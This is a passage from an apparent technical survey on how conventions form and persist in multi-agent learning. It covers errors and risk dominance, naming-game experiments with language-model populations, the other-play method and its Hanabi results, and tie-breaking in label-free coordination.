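On average, the group takes about 16,000 rounds to leave B and about 360,000 to leave A. In the long run, errors lead the group to follow A, the better convention, about 96% of the time, but a group that starts with B may not last long enough to benefit.

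With fewer errors, the group favors A more strongly in the long run but takes longer to leave B. At an error rate of 1%, it would follow A about 99% of the time but would take about 41 million rounds to leave B. A larger group lengthens the wait even more. With 100 agents and the original 5% error rate, at least 43 would have to err at once, which would take more than $10^{28}$ rounds on average.

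Errors can also favour the worse convention. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a stag hunt in which two stag hunters earn 4 each and two hare hunters earn 2 each. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter nothing. If a fraction $x$ of the population hunts stag, hunting stag earns $4x$ on average and hunting hare earns $3x + 2(1-x) = 2 + x$, so stag is better only if $x$ is above two thirds. In a group of ten with 5% errors, four simultaneous errors are enough to end a stag convention, which happens after about 970 rounds on average. Ending a hare convention takes seven simultaneous errors, which happens after about 12 million rounds on average.

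In a symmetric game with two options, the risk-dominant option is the one with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. In this stag hunt, hare is risk-dominant because it averages 2.5 and stag averages 2. Mailath and colleagues proved that errors select the risk-dominant equilibrium in large populations playing symmetric two-option games of this kind. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) attributes the same prediction for two-option games to Young.

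If $u(X,Y)$ is what a player earns by choosing $X$ when its partner chooses $Y$, A is risk-dominant when

$$u(A,A) + u(A,B) > u(B,A) + u(B,B).$$

When both players receive the same reward, $u(A,B)$ equals $u(B,A)$ and the condition reduces to $u(A,A) > u(B,B)$. The better convention is therefore always risk-dominant in a symmetric team game with only two actions. The worse one can be risk-dominant when players have separate rewards and a mismatch gives a lower reward to the player who tried the better convention. In the climbing game, players share every reward, but a third action can still cause them to get stuck in a worse convention.

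These predictions depend on how agents choose and make mistakes. Agents in the same stag hunt might explore more when rewards are low. If they err 20% of the time under the hare convention and 1% of the time under the stag convention, they leave hare after about 1,200 rounds and stag after about 500,000. Attitudes to risk can matter too. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when the better-paying and safer equilibria differ, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the better-paying one in large populations, and sufficiently risk-averse agents select the safer one. In *The Dynamics of Norms and Conventions Under Local Interactions and Imitation*, Ille finds that agents on a grid who copy their most successful neighbour can adopt the efficient convention despite its risk, provided they observe and play with the same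 small neighbourhood.

### Populations of language models

Researchers can use large language models to watch conventions form in groups of agents that weren't trained together. The classical theory is only a rough guide to these groups. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) points out that the theory's models of belief and learning don't show that language-model agents update their beliefs in the same way.

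The best-known experiment is in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). It uses the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name. Usually, the population was 24 copies of one model, which chose names from a pool of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Before each choice, the model received a record of its own last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and asked what Player 1 should choose, without mentioning a population.

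Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Populations of every model agreed on a shared name, and all except those of the oldest model, Llama 2, did so within 15 population rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed. Populations that could choose from all 26 letters always settled on A, which individual agents favoured before they had any history.

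Some populations also favoured a particular name even though their individual members did not. In one test, Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. With no history, the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. After one interaction, it nearly always kept a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch. Its choices were still balanced overall at that point, but were no longer balanced by the third interaction.

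An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the same history but the letters swapped would have chosen Q equally often, but it did so only 45.1% of the time. The model's policy was not equivariant under swapping the letters, even though its first choice looked unbiased. More agents then played M, which gave others more successful experiences with it and increased its lead, much as a small preference grows in self-play. A safety test that checks only one agent's first answer would miss this kind of bias.

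Flint Ashery and colleagues used "strong convention" for the name that populations tended to settle on and "weak convention" for the other. Every name carried the same reward, so a population that settled on the weak one was no worse off. The experiments therefore show how arbitrary conventions arise and persist, but they cannot show a population getting stuck with a convention that has a lower reward.

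They also tested how many committed agents, which always use the alternative name, it takes to overturn an established one. In theory, committed agents can deliberately cause the kind of shift that simultaneous errors can produce. In the ten-agent example above, five agents who always chose A would bring a group out of B in a single round. The experimenters filled the other agents' memories with successful uses of one name, then added a committed minority. The share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (one agent in a population of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weak name without any committed agents. The comparison between models is loose because the Llama 3 test used a larger population and a shorter memory, and measured the strong name's threshold over a different period.

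Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its familiar result. They also argued that agreement follows trivially once agents repeat whichever name last succeeded. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They asked several models who was playing against them, and every answer described a single opponent. If each agent had kept its first successful name, different pairs would have settled on different names and the group would not have reached agreement. Remembering the game's usual result also wouldn't explain why committed minorities can reverse that result. Flint Ashery and colleagues make a good case that interaction matters, but they accept that the models may still have learned from their training data to repeat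 a successful choice.

Later work suggests that the details of the prompt matter. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) rebuilt the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 24 agents, the letters Q and M, and 20 runs for each of eight designs. The agents reached agreement in every design. In the seven designs that asked the model to advise Player 1 as an outside observer, the agents settled on M in between 30% and 55% of runs, which is compatible with a fair coin. When the prompt addressed the model as a player, they settled on M in all 20 runs and agreed about three times as fast as in the baseline.

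Downes and colleagues also tested the explanation based on mirror-image histories. In their baseline, the model was more loyal to M than to Q by 20 percentage points, yet only 35% of populations settled on M. With the first-person prompt, it was more loyal to Q by 24 points, yet every population settled on M. The low share for M in the baseline may be chance, since there were only 20 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the first-person result. So this pair of histories alone can't predict the winner, at least for this model. Sonnet 4.6 also favoured M before it had any history, so their test did not repeat the case in which individuals start out unbiased.

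*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared several models with the classical simulated naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 interactions to reach agreement. Every model that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster. Giving each agent its own ordering of the names slowed the models but did not stop them from agreeing, so part of their speed came from the shared order of the list. In one run, six committed agents in a population of 24 overturned an established name in 162 interactions. Their 25% share matches the threshold found in experiments with people.

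Chance, as well as bias, can affect which convention a group adopts. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) finds that populations can drift to a shared name even without rewards, and that larger populations and richer communication reduce this drift.

Who meets whom also changes how easily a population abandons a convention. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents, using tables of choice probabilities extracted from four language models instead of calling a model at every step. In the most uneven network, where a few agents had many connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a name was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions.

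The network also sometimes changed which name won. When any agent could meet any other, GPT-4o populations choosing between "she" and "he" settled on "she" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with more. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, they settled on "he" in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000. So a test on a freely mixing population may be a poor guide to which convention a deployed group will adopt and how easily an attacker could replace it.

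### When one convention pays less

The naming-game results don't show whether language models get stuck when a more rewarding option exists. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from a minimum-effort game, in which everyone's gain depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B, never reached the efficient outcome before optimisation. After GEPA, a method that automatically improves prompts, OLMo reached it 99.5% of the time and earned about 1.98. Qwen still never reached it and earned 0.5 in every run.

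Qwen's steady low reward looks like a stable but inferior habit. With a second method, CREDIT, Qwen reached the efficient outcome 33% of the time on average, with a spread consistent with one complete success and two complete failures in three runs. This suggests that Qwen could play the efficient outcome but did not reliably find it. The failures before optimisation are weaker evidence of an inferior convention, because models that never reach the efficient outcome may just be playing badly.

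*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a clearer trap, a stag hunt with ten language-model agents. An agent that chooses hare always earns 12, while one that chooses stag earns 20 if all ten do and nothing otherwise. An agent should choose stag only if it sees at least a 60% chance that all nine others will too. If the others choose independently, each must be about 94.5% likely to choose stag for that chance to reach 60%. The agents learn from the prompt that everyone earns far more by coordinating on stag, so the game tests their trust in one another more than their ability to discover the better convention.

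### Why other-play does not address lock-in

Other-play relabels an agent's partners using the symmetries of the task, but the climbing game has no equivalent options to swap. The payoffs 11 and 7 each appear in only one cell, so any relabelling that preserves the table must leave a0, b0, a1 and b1 where they are, and therefore a2 and b2 as well. Other-play is then the same as self-play, so ordinary learners would learn in the same way and end up with the payoff of 7.

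The penalty game does have a symmetry, because swapping the first and third actions for both agents leaves the payoffs unchanged. If both agents choose the first action under other-play, the relabelling turns one agent's choice into the third action half the time, so they earn $(10+k)/2$ on average. When $k$ is below −6, this is less than the 2 they get from the safe second action. Other-play therefore favours the safe action, even though a team that always trained and played together could earn 10. The safe action is sensible for strangers who cannot agree on the first or third. Hu and colleagues designed other-play to close the SP-XP gap between such strangers, but there is no such gap when every run settles on the same inferior convention.

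## How does other-play work, and how much does it help?

Other-play trains an agent with randomly relabelled versions of itself, so the agent earns full reward only for habits that still work when its partner uses different labels. Hu and colleagues introduced the idea with a small game in which strangers do best by making the one choice that agents trained by self-play would never make.

### The lever game

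Two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive the amount written on it; otherwise, they get nothing. Nine levers are marked 1 and one is marked 0.9. The players have no shared names or positions for the levers, so they can't single out one of the nine in a way that a new partner would recognise.

A team that trains together settles on one of the levers worth 1 and matches every time. Two strangers who each pick one of those nine levers at random match one time in nine and average 0.11. If both instead pull the lever worth 0.9, they always match and earn 0.9. The lower payoff helps strangers because it makes that lever stand out. If all ten levers paid 1, strangers would average only 0.1.

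The players gain nothing by mixing the two plans. Suppose each pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$ and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Their expected reward is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

The expected payoff is 0.11 at $q=0$, about 0.25 at $q=\tfrac12$ and 0.9 at $q=1$. It is lowest, at just under 0.1, when $q$ is about 11%. A mixture does badly because one player often pulls the 0.9 lever while the other pulls a different one.

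The 0.9 lever can be a player's best choice even when a stranger is unlikely to pull it. If the stranger pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, it has an expected reward of $0.9q$, while each other lever has $(1-q)/9$. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice whenever $q$ is above 11%. But it works only if both players were designed to meet strangers, because a partner trained in self-play never pulls it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would stick to the levers worth 1.

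Hu and colleagues trained agents on this game with 30 seeds per method. The self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but almost always failed with agents from other runs. The other-play agents earned 0.9 with both kinds of partner.

People might instead solve such a game by using a detail that stands out, such as a lever's colour. The economist Thomas Schelling called such solutions focal points. Language models can also use these details, but they don't always agree on when to do so. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had several models write programs for a version with one lever worth 1.01 and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs pulled the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably pulled the one worth more.

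### The objective

Self-play looks for the joint policy $\pi = (\pi^1, \pi^2)$ with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play relabels the second player's policy before it measures the return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

$\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries of the task, and each symmetry $\phi$ is equally likely. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022) explain in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* that the symmetries in the lever game are the ways of reordering the nine equal levers. There are $9! = 362{,}880$ of them. A random reordering turns "pull lever 1" into pulling any of the nine equal levers with the same probability, so a joint policy of always pulling lever 1 scores $1/9$. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a joint policy of always pulling it still scores 0.9.

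The formula relabels only the second player, but Hu and colleagues proved that the result is the same if both players independently draw a random relabelling.

The proof starts from the fact that relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing. Every possible course of the game becomes a relabelled course with the same probability and the same rewards. So for any symmetry $\phi_1$,

$$J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = J\big(\phi_1(\pi^1),\, \phi_1(\phi(\pi^2))\big).$$

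Because this holds for every $\phi_1$, it also holds on average when $\phi_1$ is random:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi}\, J\big(\phi_1(\pi^1),\, \phi_1(\phi(\pi^2))\big).$$

The second player now has two relabellings, one after the other. Two symmetries in a row make another symmetry, and every symmetry can be undone. If we hold $\phi_1$ fixed and let $\phi$ run through all of $\Phi$, the combination $\phi_2 = \phi_1 \phi$ also runs through all of $\Phi$, taking each value exactly once. Whatever $\phi_1$ is, then, $\phi_2$ is equally likely to be any symmetry, which makes the two independent. This gives

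$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\, J\big(\phi_1(\pi^1),\, \phi_2(\pi^2)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the average return when each player draws its own relabelling before the game and keeps it throughout. It is also the average cross-play return of strangers who have learned the same policy but attached its labels at random. In the lever game, each player following the relabelled "pull lever 1" policy pulls one of the nine levers at random, so the players match one time in nine, as before.

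Hu and colleagues concluded that other-play is the best method that designers without shared labels could agree on. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that this argument relies on the objective having only one best policy. The proof above doesn't rely on that, but it covers only relabelled versions of one policy. Two training runs may produce policies that no relabelling can turn into each other, and the objective doesn't measure how well those policies work together.

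### The training loop

Other-play needs no new learning algorithm. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random symmetry, or relabelling, $\phi_i$ for each agent $i$. It translates everything the agent observes into the agent's own labels, and translates the agent's action back before carrying it out. An agent with policy $\pi^i$ therefore affects the game exactly as the policy $\phi_i(\pi^i)$ would. By the first step of the proof, relabelling only one of two players would work just as well.

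Hu and colleagues compare other-play with domain randomisation, in which engineers vary an irrelevant feature during training so that a program learns not to rely on it. For example, an object detector should recognise a chair from any camera angle. In other-play, the irrelevant feature is how a partner happens to break the task's symmetries.

In Hanabi, the program permutes the five colours at random for each agent. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, start to develop a code in which a blue hint means "discard your first card" and every other colour means something else. In one game, the program swaps red and blue in Alice's labels and leaves Bob's alone. When Alice hints blue, Bob receives a red hint and responds as he has learned to for red. Over many games, the hint Alice calls blue reaches Bob as each of the five colours equally often, so he responds as she intended only one time in five.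 The code then earns little reward, and learning stops reinforcing it.

The hint keeps its literal content because the program relabels the cards and stacks along with the hints. Bob still learns which of his cards share a colour, and he can see how far that colour's stack has grown. Under other-play, agents can still use this information and build on it.

Other-play requires designers to give the training program a list of the task's symmetries, which Forkel and colleagues call the method's big drawback. The symmetries are obvious in Hanabi, but finding them in an unfamiliar task can be computationally hard. Muglich and colleagues add that other-play doesn't guarantee an equivariant policy. The network has to learn from examples that the colours are interchangeable, and it may learn this only in part.

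### The first Hanabi results

In 2020, Hu and colleagues added other-play to SAD, both with and without the auxiliary task of predicting cards. As in their self-play experiment, they trained 12 agents per method, three for each of four network designs. The networks had one or two ordinary layers before two layers with memory, and some had a connection that bypassed the memory layers. Every pair of agents trained by the same method then played 10,000 games.

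| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | SP-XP gap | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 | 18.28 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the Hanabi agents' average cross-play score by almost 13 points and barely lowered their self-play score. In the lever game, by contrast, an agent has to give up some reward to be compatible with partners it hasn't trained with.

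The auxiliary task alone helped more than other-play alone, by about 2.3 points, even though nobody had designed it for play with unfamiliar partners. The size of that lead is uncertain. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.65 and 0.69, but each agent appears in many pairs, so a few bad agents can lower a large share of the scores. The auxiliary task stayed ahead when Hu and colleagues left out the worst agent from each group. However, it was made for Hanabi, and a designer adapting it to another setting would have to work out which facts the agents should predict.

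Other-play and the auxiliary task worked best together. Adding other-play to the agents with the auxiliary task raised their average score by 4.4 points, and the score no longer depended much on the worst agent. In a small test, the best agent from this group also did better with people than a self-play agent did.

The average of 15.32 for other-play alone combines good games with failed ones. Muglich and colleagues tested the same 12 agents and found that they lost all three lives in 30.8% of cross-play games. If those games score 0, as in the rules Muglich and colleagues describe, the remaining games average about 22. Most of the lost points then come from the failed games, and only a few from slightly worse play in the rest.

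Whether a pair collapsed depended partly on network size. With other-play alone, the agents with the simplest networks worked together almost perfectly. As the networks became more complicated, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores dropped. Self-play scores stayed near 24 in every group, so a developer looking only at self-play would have had no reason to prefer a smaller network. Hu and colleagues link the drop in cross-play scores to how much the networks can represent. A small network may be unable to learn the more elaborate codes, which would leave fewer policies that separate runs could settle on. The evidence for this explanation is thin because there were only three agents per design.

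Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a newer network in *Off-Belief Learning* and got similar results. Their five agents, trained with other-play and the auxiliary task, averaged 24.14 in self-play and 21.77 in cross-play. In three-player games, the cross-play average was only 17.36.

Network design affected the results in 2020, so tests on agents that differ only in seed might overstate how well other-play would work when separate teams write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a newer cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 versions of an other-play program by changing details such as the type of network, the number of layers, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. They dropped the 11 versions whose agents scored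 below 5 in self-play.

Among the other 11 versions, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 in cross-play and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This supports the usual practice of testing with different seeds, at least for other-play in this game. It is still a weak test of independence, because one team wrote all the versions and chose how they differed. The experiment also had no group without other-play, so it doesn't measure how much the method helped.

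### Conventions that survive the relabelling

Other-play can't remove some of the codes that agents can learn in Hanabi, because those codes don't depend on which colour is which. Hu and colleagues found an example when they looked for the partner that did worst with their best agent trained with other-play alone. That partner used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are permuted.

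The best agent instead used colour hints mainly to tell its partner to keep a card, or to clarify a rank hint that followed. Hu and colleagues say experienced players don't usually play this way, but people can easily understand it. When an agent with this habit plays with one that has the "fifth card" habit, a hint meant to protect a card can make the partner play a card that doesn't fit and lose a life.

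By a rough count, other-play removes nearly all simple codes but leaves enough for separate runs to disagree. In a simple code, the colour of a hint alone determines the response. Each of the five colour hints can call for any of ten plays or discards, which gives $10^5 = 100{,}000$ codes. Other-play leaves only the codes that are unchanged by every permutation of the colours, which are the ten that assign the same response to all five. That removes 99.99% of the codes, but two runs that each picked one of the remaining ten at random would still disagree nine times out of ten.

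Richer codes can also survive if they refer to colours by their role in the game. A player could repeat the colour of the previous hint to mean one thing and switch colours to mean another. Permuting the colours doesn't change whether two hints have the same colour, so the code still works. A code that gives a special meaning to the colour of the tallest stack also still works.

Rank hints leave even more room for arbitrary conventions. The ranks are not interchangeable, so other-play never relabels them. It therefore rules out none of the 100,000 simple rank codes, even though a code in which hinting 1 means "discard your first card" and hinting 2 means "play your third" is just as arbitrary as one based on colours.

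In practice, agents trained with other-play often use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. Hu and colleagues (2021) found that their other-play agents did this consistently. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. The team has played the red 1 and red 2, and a player draws the red 3. The partner hints "3", and the player takes this to mean that the new card is red and plays it, although the hint gives only its rank.

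This habit does little harm when other-play agents that all share it play together, which helps to explain their cross-play average of nearly 22. It is still a convention, because a different habit would also have worked. Cui and colleagues trained agents to prefer colour hints by giving them an extra reward for such hints early in training.

### What else Hu and colleagues tried

Before they chose other-play, Hu and colleagues tried three methods that don't use symmetries. Two of them come from research on how people reason about each other in games. In k-level reasoning, a level 0 agent acts at random, a level 1 agent learns to play well with it, a level 2 agent learns to play well with level 1, and so on. Cognitive hierarchies are similar, except that each new agent trains with all the levels below it. The researchers hoped that agents which start from a partner with no conventions would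 develop fewer arbitrary ones.

Neither cognitive hierarchies nor k-level reasoning taught the agents to play Hanabi well. After five levels of cognitive hierarchies, the agents averaged 7.22 in self-play and 2.04 in cross-play. After ten levels of k-level reasoning, they averaged 6.54 in self-play and 2.05 in cross-play, and the scores rose and fell from level to level. Five levels of cognitive hierarchies usually took several days to train, while SAD and other-play reached 23 points in self-play in less than 20 hours.

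The third method was to train several agents as a population, so that no agent could adapt to a single partner. Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four. Agents averaged about 23.5 with members of their own population and about 20 with members of the other. The score of 20 is higher than the 15.32 for other-play alone, but the agents in the two populations differed less in their settings, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The populations gave colour hints different meanings, and both broke the symmetry between colours. Agents from different populations did well together mainly because they seldom gave colour hints, and Hu and colleagues found the agents hard to play with.

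Hu and colleagues remarked that, in hindsight, all three methods had to fail in the lever game. With k-level reasoning, for example, the level 0 agent pulls each of the ten levers equally often. The level 1 agent can then expect 0.1 from a lever worth 1 and 0.09 from the lever worth 0.9, so it picks one of the nine levers worth 1. Agents at every higher level copy that choice. The agents in another run will probably pick a different lever, in which case agents from the two runs never pull the same lever when paired.

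Hanabi was easier. A hint there has a literal meaning that doesn't depend on any convention, so a level 1 agent can learn something useful that other runs will also learn. When Cui and colleagues tried k-level reasoning again, one level at a time but with newer training software, the level 5 agents averaged 17.17 in cross-play. Training all the levels at once raised the average to 22.14.

The order of training matters because an agent can adapt too closely to a partner that never changes. When the levels trained one at a time, level 5 agents scored 22.77 with the level 4 agents they had trained with and 17.04 with level 4 agents from other runs. When all the levels trained together, each agent had to adapt to a partner that was still learning and often acted at random, and level 5 agents scored 23.47 with their training partners and 23.16 with unfamiliar ones. With unfamiliar level 4 partners,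 level 5 agents lost all their lives in 19.8% of games after training one level at a time and in 0.6% after training all levels together.

Cui and colleagues also trained an agent to play well with all the levels at once. It averaged 23.29 in cross-play, about 1.5 points more than the other-play agents in the same comparison. Later methods have scored above 24.

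## Is other-play the best that agents without shared labels can do?

Besides reporting good scores for other-play in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues analyzed the choice of a training method as a game between designers. Each designer picks a method, trains an agent alone and gets whatever that agent scores with the other designers' agents. They claimed that everyone using other-play is an equilibrium of this game, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score when the designers share no labels.

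That holds only if the other-play objective has a single best policy, apart from relabelled versions of it. If two distinct policies tie for best, two designers may find different ones. Treutlein and colleagues found such a tie in a game with only two levers.

### The label-free coordination game

Treutlein and colleagues use a label-free coordination game to define what it means to share no labels. Each designer receives a copy of the same task with the states, actions, observations and players randomly renumbered. She knows the rules of her copy but not how its numbers correspond to anyone else's. She trains a whole team on it and keeps one member. The kept members from all the designers then play the original task together.

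Suppose there are two designers, and designer $i$ runs the learning algorithm $\sigma_i$ on her copy. Let $\pi^{(i)}$ be the resulting joint policy, translated back into the labels of the original task. Both designers receive

$$U(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[J\big(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2\big)\right],$$

where the average covers the random copies, the translations and the randomness of training. The label-free coordination problem is to find the one algorithm $\sigma$ that makes $U(\sigma,\sigma)$ as large as possible, which is the best method to recommend to everybody.

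The designers can't solve this problem just by agreeing on a random seed. Renumbering changes the data the algorithm learns from, so two runs with the same seed may still end in different conventions.

### Two levers and two rounds

In the two-stage lever game, two agents each pull one of two levers, and then do so again. They earn +1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't. After the first round, each agent sees which lever the other pulled.

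Without labels, neither agent can single out a lever in the first round, so both choose at random and match half the time. After a match, both can identify the lever they just pulled, and they are sure to match again if both repeat it. Since there is only one other lever, they can identify that one too, and they are also sure to match if both switch to it.

After a mismatch, the agents are in mirror-image positions and have no way to decide who should give way. If each repeats its choice with probability $p$, they match when exactly one of them repeats. Their expected reward in the second round is

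$$2p(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = -(1-2p)^2.$$

This is at most 0, which they reach by tossing a fair coin. The best total for either plan is therefore

$$\tfrac12(1+1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = \tfrac12.$$

An agent that repeats after a match does badly with one that switches, because every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second. Their total is

$$\tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(-1+0) = -\tfrac12.$$

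If a share $r$ of a large population repeats and the rest switch, two randomly chosen agents average $\tfrac12(2r-1)^2$. This is 0 for an even split and only 0.32 when 90% of the agents repeat.

Relabelling can't remove this tie, because an agent that repeats its choice still repeats it after the two levers swap names. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies with other-play, which split 51% to 49% between the two plans. Ten of the runs averaged −0.03 in cross-play with each other.

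Treutlein and colleagues suggest that ties may also explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play that Hu and colleagues found for plain other-play in Hanabi. The rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card" fits this explanation because it stays the same however the colours are swapped. But an exact tie requires both agents to have reached the best possible value of the objective, and Hanabi is too large to check whether they have. Some of the gap may come from imperfect training.

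### Breaking the tie

Designers can avoid the problem if they all rank the tied policies the same way. In other-play with tie-breaking, each designer runs other-play several times and keeps the policy that scores highest on a shared tie-breaking function. The function must give different scores to policies that differ in more than their labels. It must also give the same score to relabelled versions of one policy, so that designers with differently numbered copies make the same choice.

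Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with tie-breaking solves the label-free coordination problem, and that no designer gains by abandoning it alone. The proof first sets an upper limit on what any shared algorithm can achieve. Random renumbering makes the designers' agents behave, on average, like a team whose policy stays the same under every symmetry. Such a team's return equals its other-play value, so it can't exceed the maximum of the other-play objective. With tie-breaking, all the designers choose equivalent policies that reach this maximum.

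Treutlein and colleagues built a tie-breaking function that first rewrites each game's history by numbering actions in the order they first appeared. A pair that matches and then repeats produces "0, 0" whichever lever it pulled, and a pair that matches and then switches produces "0, 1". A neural network with random weights then turns each rewritten history into a number, called a hash value. The designers share the seed that generates these weights. A policy's score is its average hash value over many games.

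Cross-play in the two-stage game rose from −0.03 to 0.14 when each designer had two policies to choose from, to 0.48 with four, and to the maximum of 0.50 with eight. The result for two policies is close to the average of 0.125 that the formula above gives if each run is equally likely to produce either plan. A designer with two runs then has a 75% chance of finding the plan that the hash function prefers.

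Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless thought that their solution defeated the purpose of zero-shot coordination. They thought repeating after a match was more reasonable than switching, but only 4 of the 20 random hash networks they tried selected repeating, and the other 16 led everyone to switch. Designers who use such a function succeed because they have agreed in advance on an arbitrary rule for choosing conventions, which is the kind of agreement zero-shot coordination was supposed to do without.

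Some tie-breaking rules are less arbitrary. A preference for simple policies, or for policies in which the agents' actions are closely correlated, would select repeating. An arbitrary function could still be useful when a central authority can recommend one to every designer but can't arrange joint training.

For the general problem, Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter setting in which designers can agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm, but not on code, parameters or random seeds. The researchers admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, so this version has no precise mathematical definition.

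### When every other-play solution looks arbitrary

In the two-stage game, a sensible tie-breaking rule can pick a sensible policy. Treutlein and colleagues designed the asymmetric lever game to show that other-play sometimes leaves no sensible policy to pick. The game has three levers and three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, the agents earn +1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and −1 otherwise. In the last round, they earn +1 if the first agent pulls lever 3, whatever the second agent does.

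The last round needs no coordination, but it gives the agents different roles. After a mismatch in the first round, they can now use a rule such as "the agent with the extra task moves to its partner's lever". Either this rule or its opposite, in which the partner moves, guarantees a match in the second round. After a match, the agents can either repeat or switch, so there are four tied policies. Each earns an average of 0 in the first round, then 1 in the second and 1 in the third, for a total of 2.

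The extra task doesn't indicate which agent should move. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer the agents to toss coins after a mismatch, as they do in the two-stage game. If everyone does this and repeats after a match, the second round is worth ½ on average and the total is 1.5.

| How the population plays | Average total for strangers |
|---|---|
| Other-play, with everyone on the same one of the four policies | 2 |
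| Coin toss after a mismatch, repeat after a match | 1.5 |
| Other-play, split evenly among the four policies | 1 |

For strangers with no tie-breaking rule, the coin toss is therefore better than other-play. In the experiment, other-play agents averaged 0.90 in cross-play, and tie-breaking among 32 policies raised this to 1.97. But an algorithm that solves the label-free problem will never learn the coin toss, because designers who share a tie-breaking function can earn 2. A better algorithm for the label-free problem would not correct this, because the fault in this game is in how the problem is defined.

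### Older work on coordination without labels

Economists had faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) studied players with identical preferences who repeat a coordination game and are uncertain how their partners will choose among its equilibria. In some of their examples, players use precedent as a focal point, because a choice on which they have already matched stands out.

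In their solution for three actions, both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they repeat their choice. Otherwise, both take the action that neither chose, so they always match from the second round onwards. A third lever would also help in the two-stage game. The first round would be worth $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$ and the second would always be worth 1, so the total would rise from ½ to ⅔. The tie would also disappear, because after a match the two unused levers would look alike and only repeating would guarantee another match.

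With two actions, however, Haller and Crawford allow players who have matched to either repeat or alternate. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that one player might expect repetition while the other expects alternation. Treutlein and colleagues later raised a similar objection to other-play. Goyal and Janssen distinguish a pair of strategies that is best for the players together from a strategy that each player can find alone. The two are the same only when there is a single best pair. Otherwise, they argue, the players still need a convention for choosing between the best pairs, which is itself a coordination problem.

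Goyal and Janssen report that an endlessly repeated game without shared labels has a single best solution for three actions but several for two, four, and six or more. For five actions, whether there is one or several depends on how much the players discount later rounds. Treutlein and colleagues note that with ten levers and two rounds, repeating is the only optimal response to a match in the first round. With more rounds, repeating can again tie with another strategy. For example, two agents might mismatch at first and then match on one of the two levers they had pulled. Both can now identify the other lever too, so they could alternate between the two.

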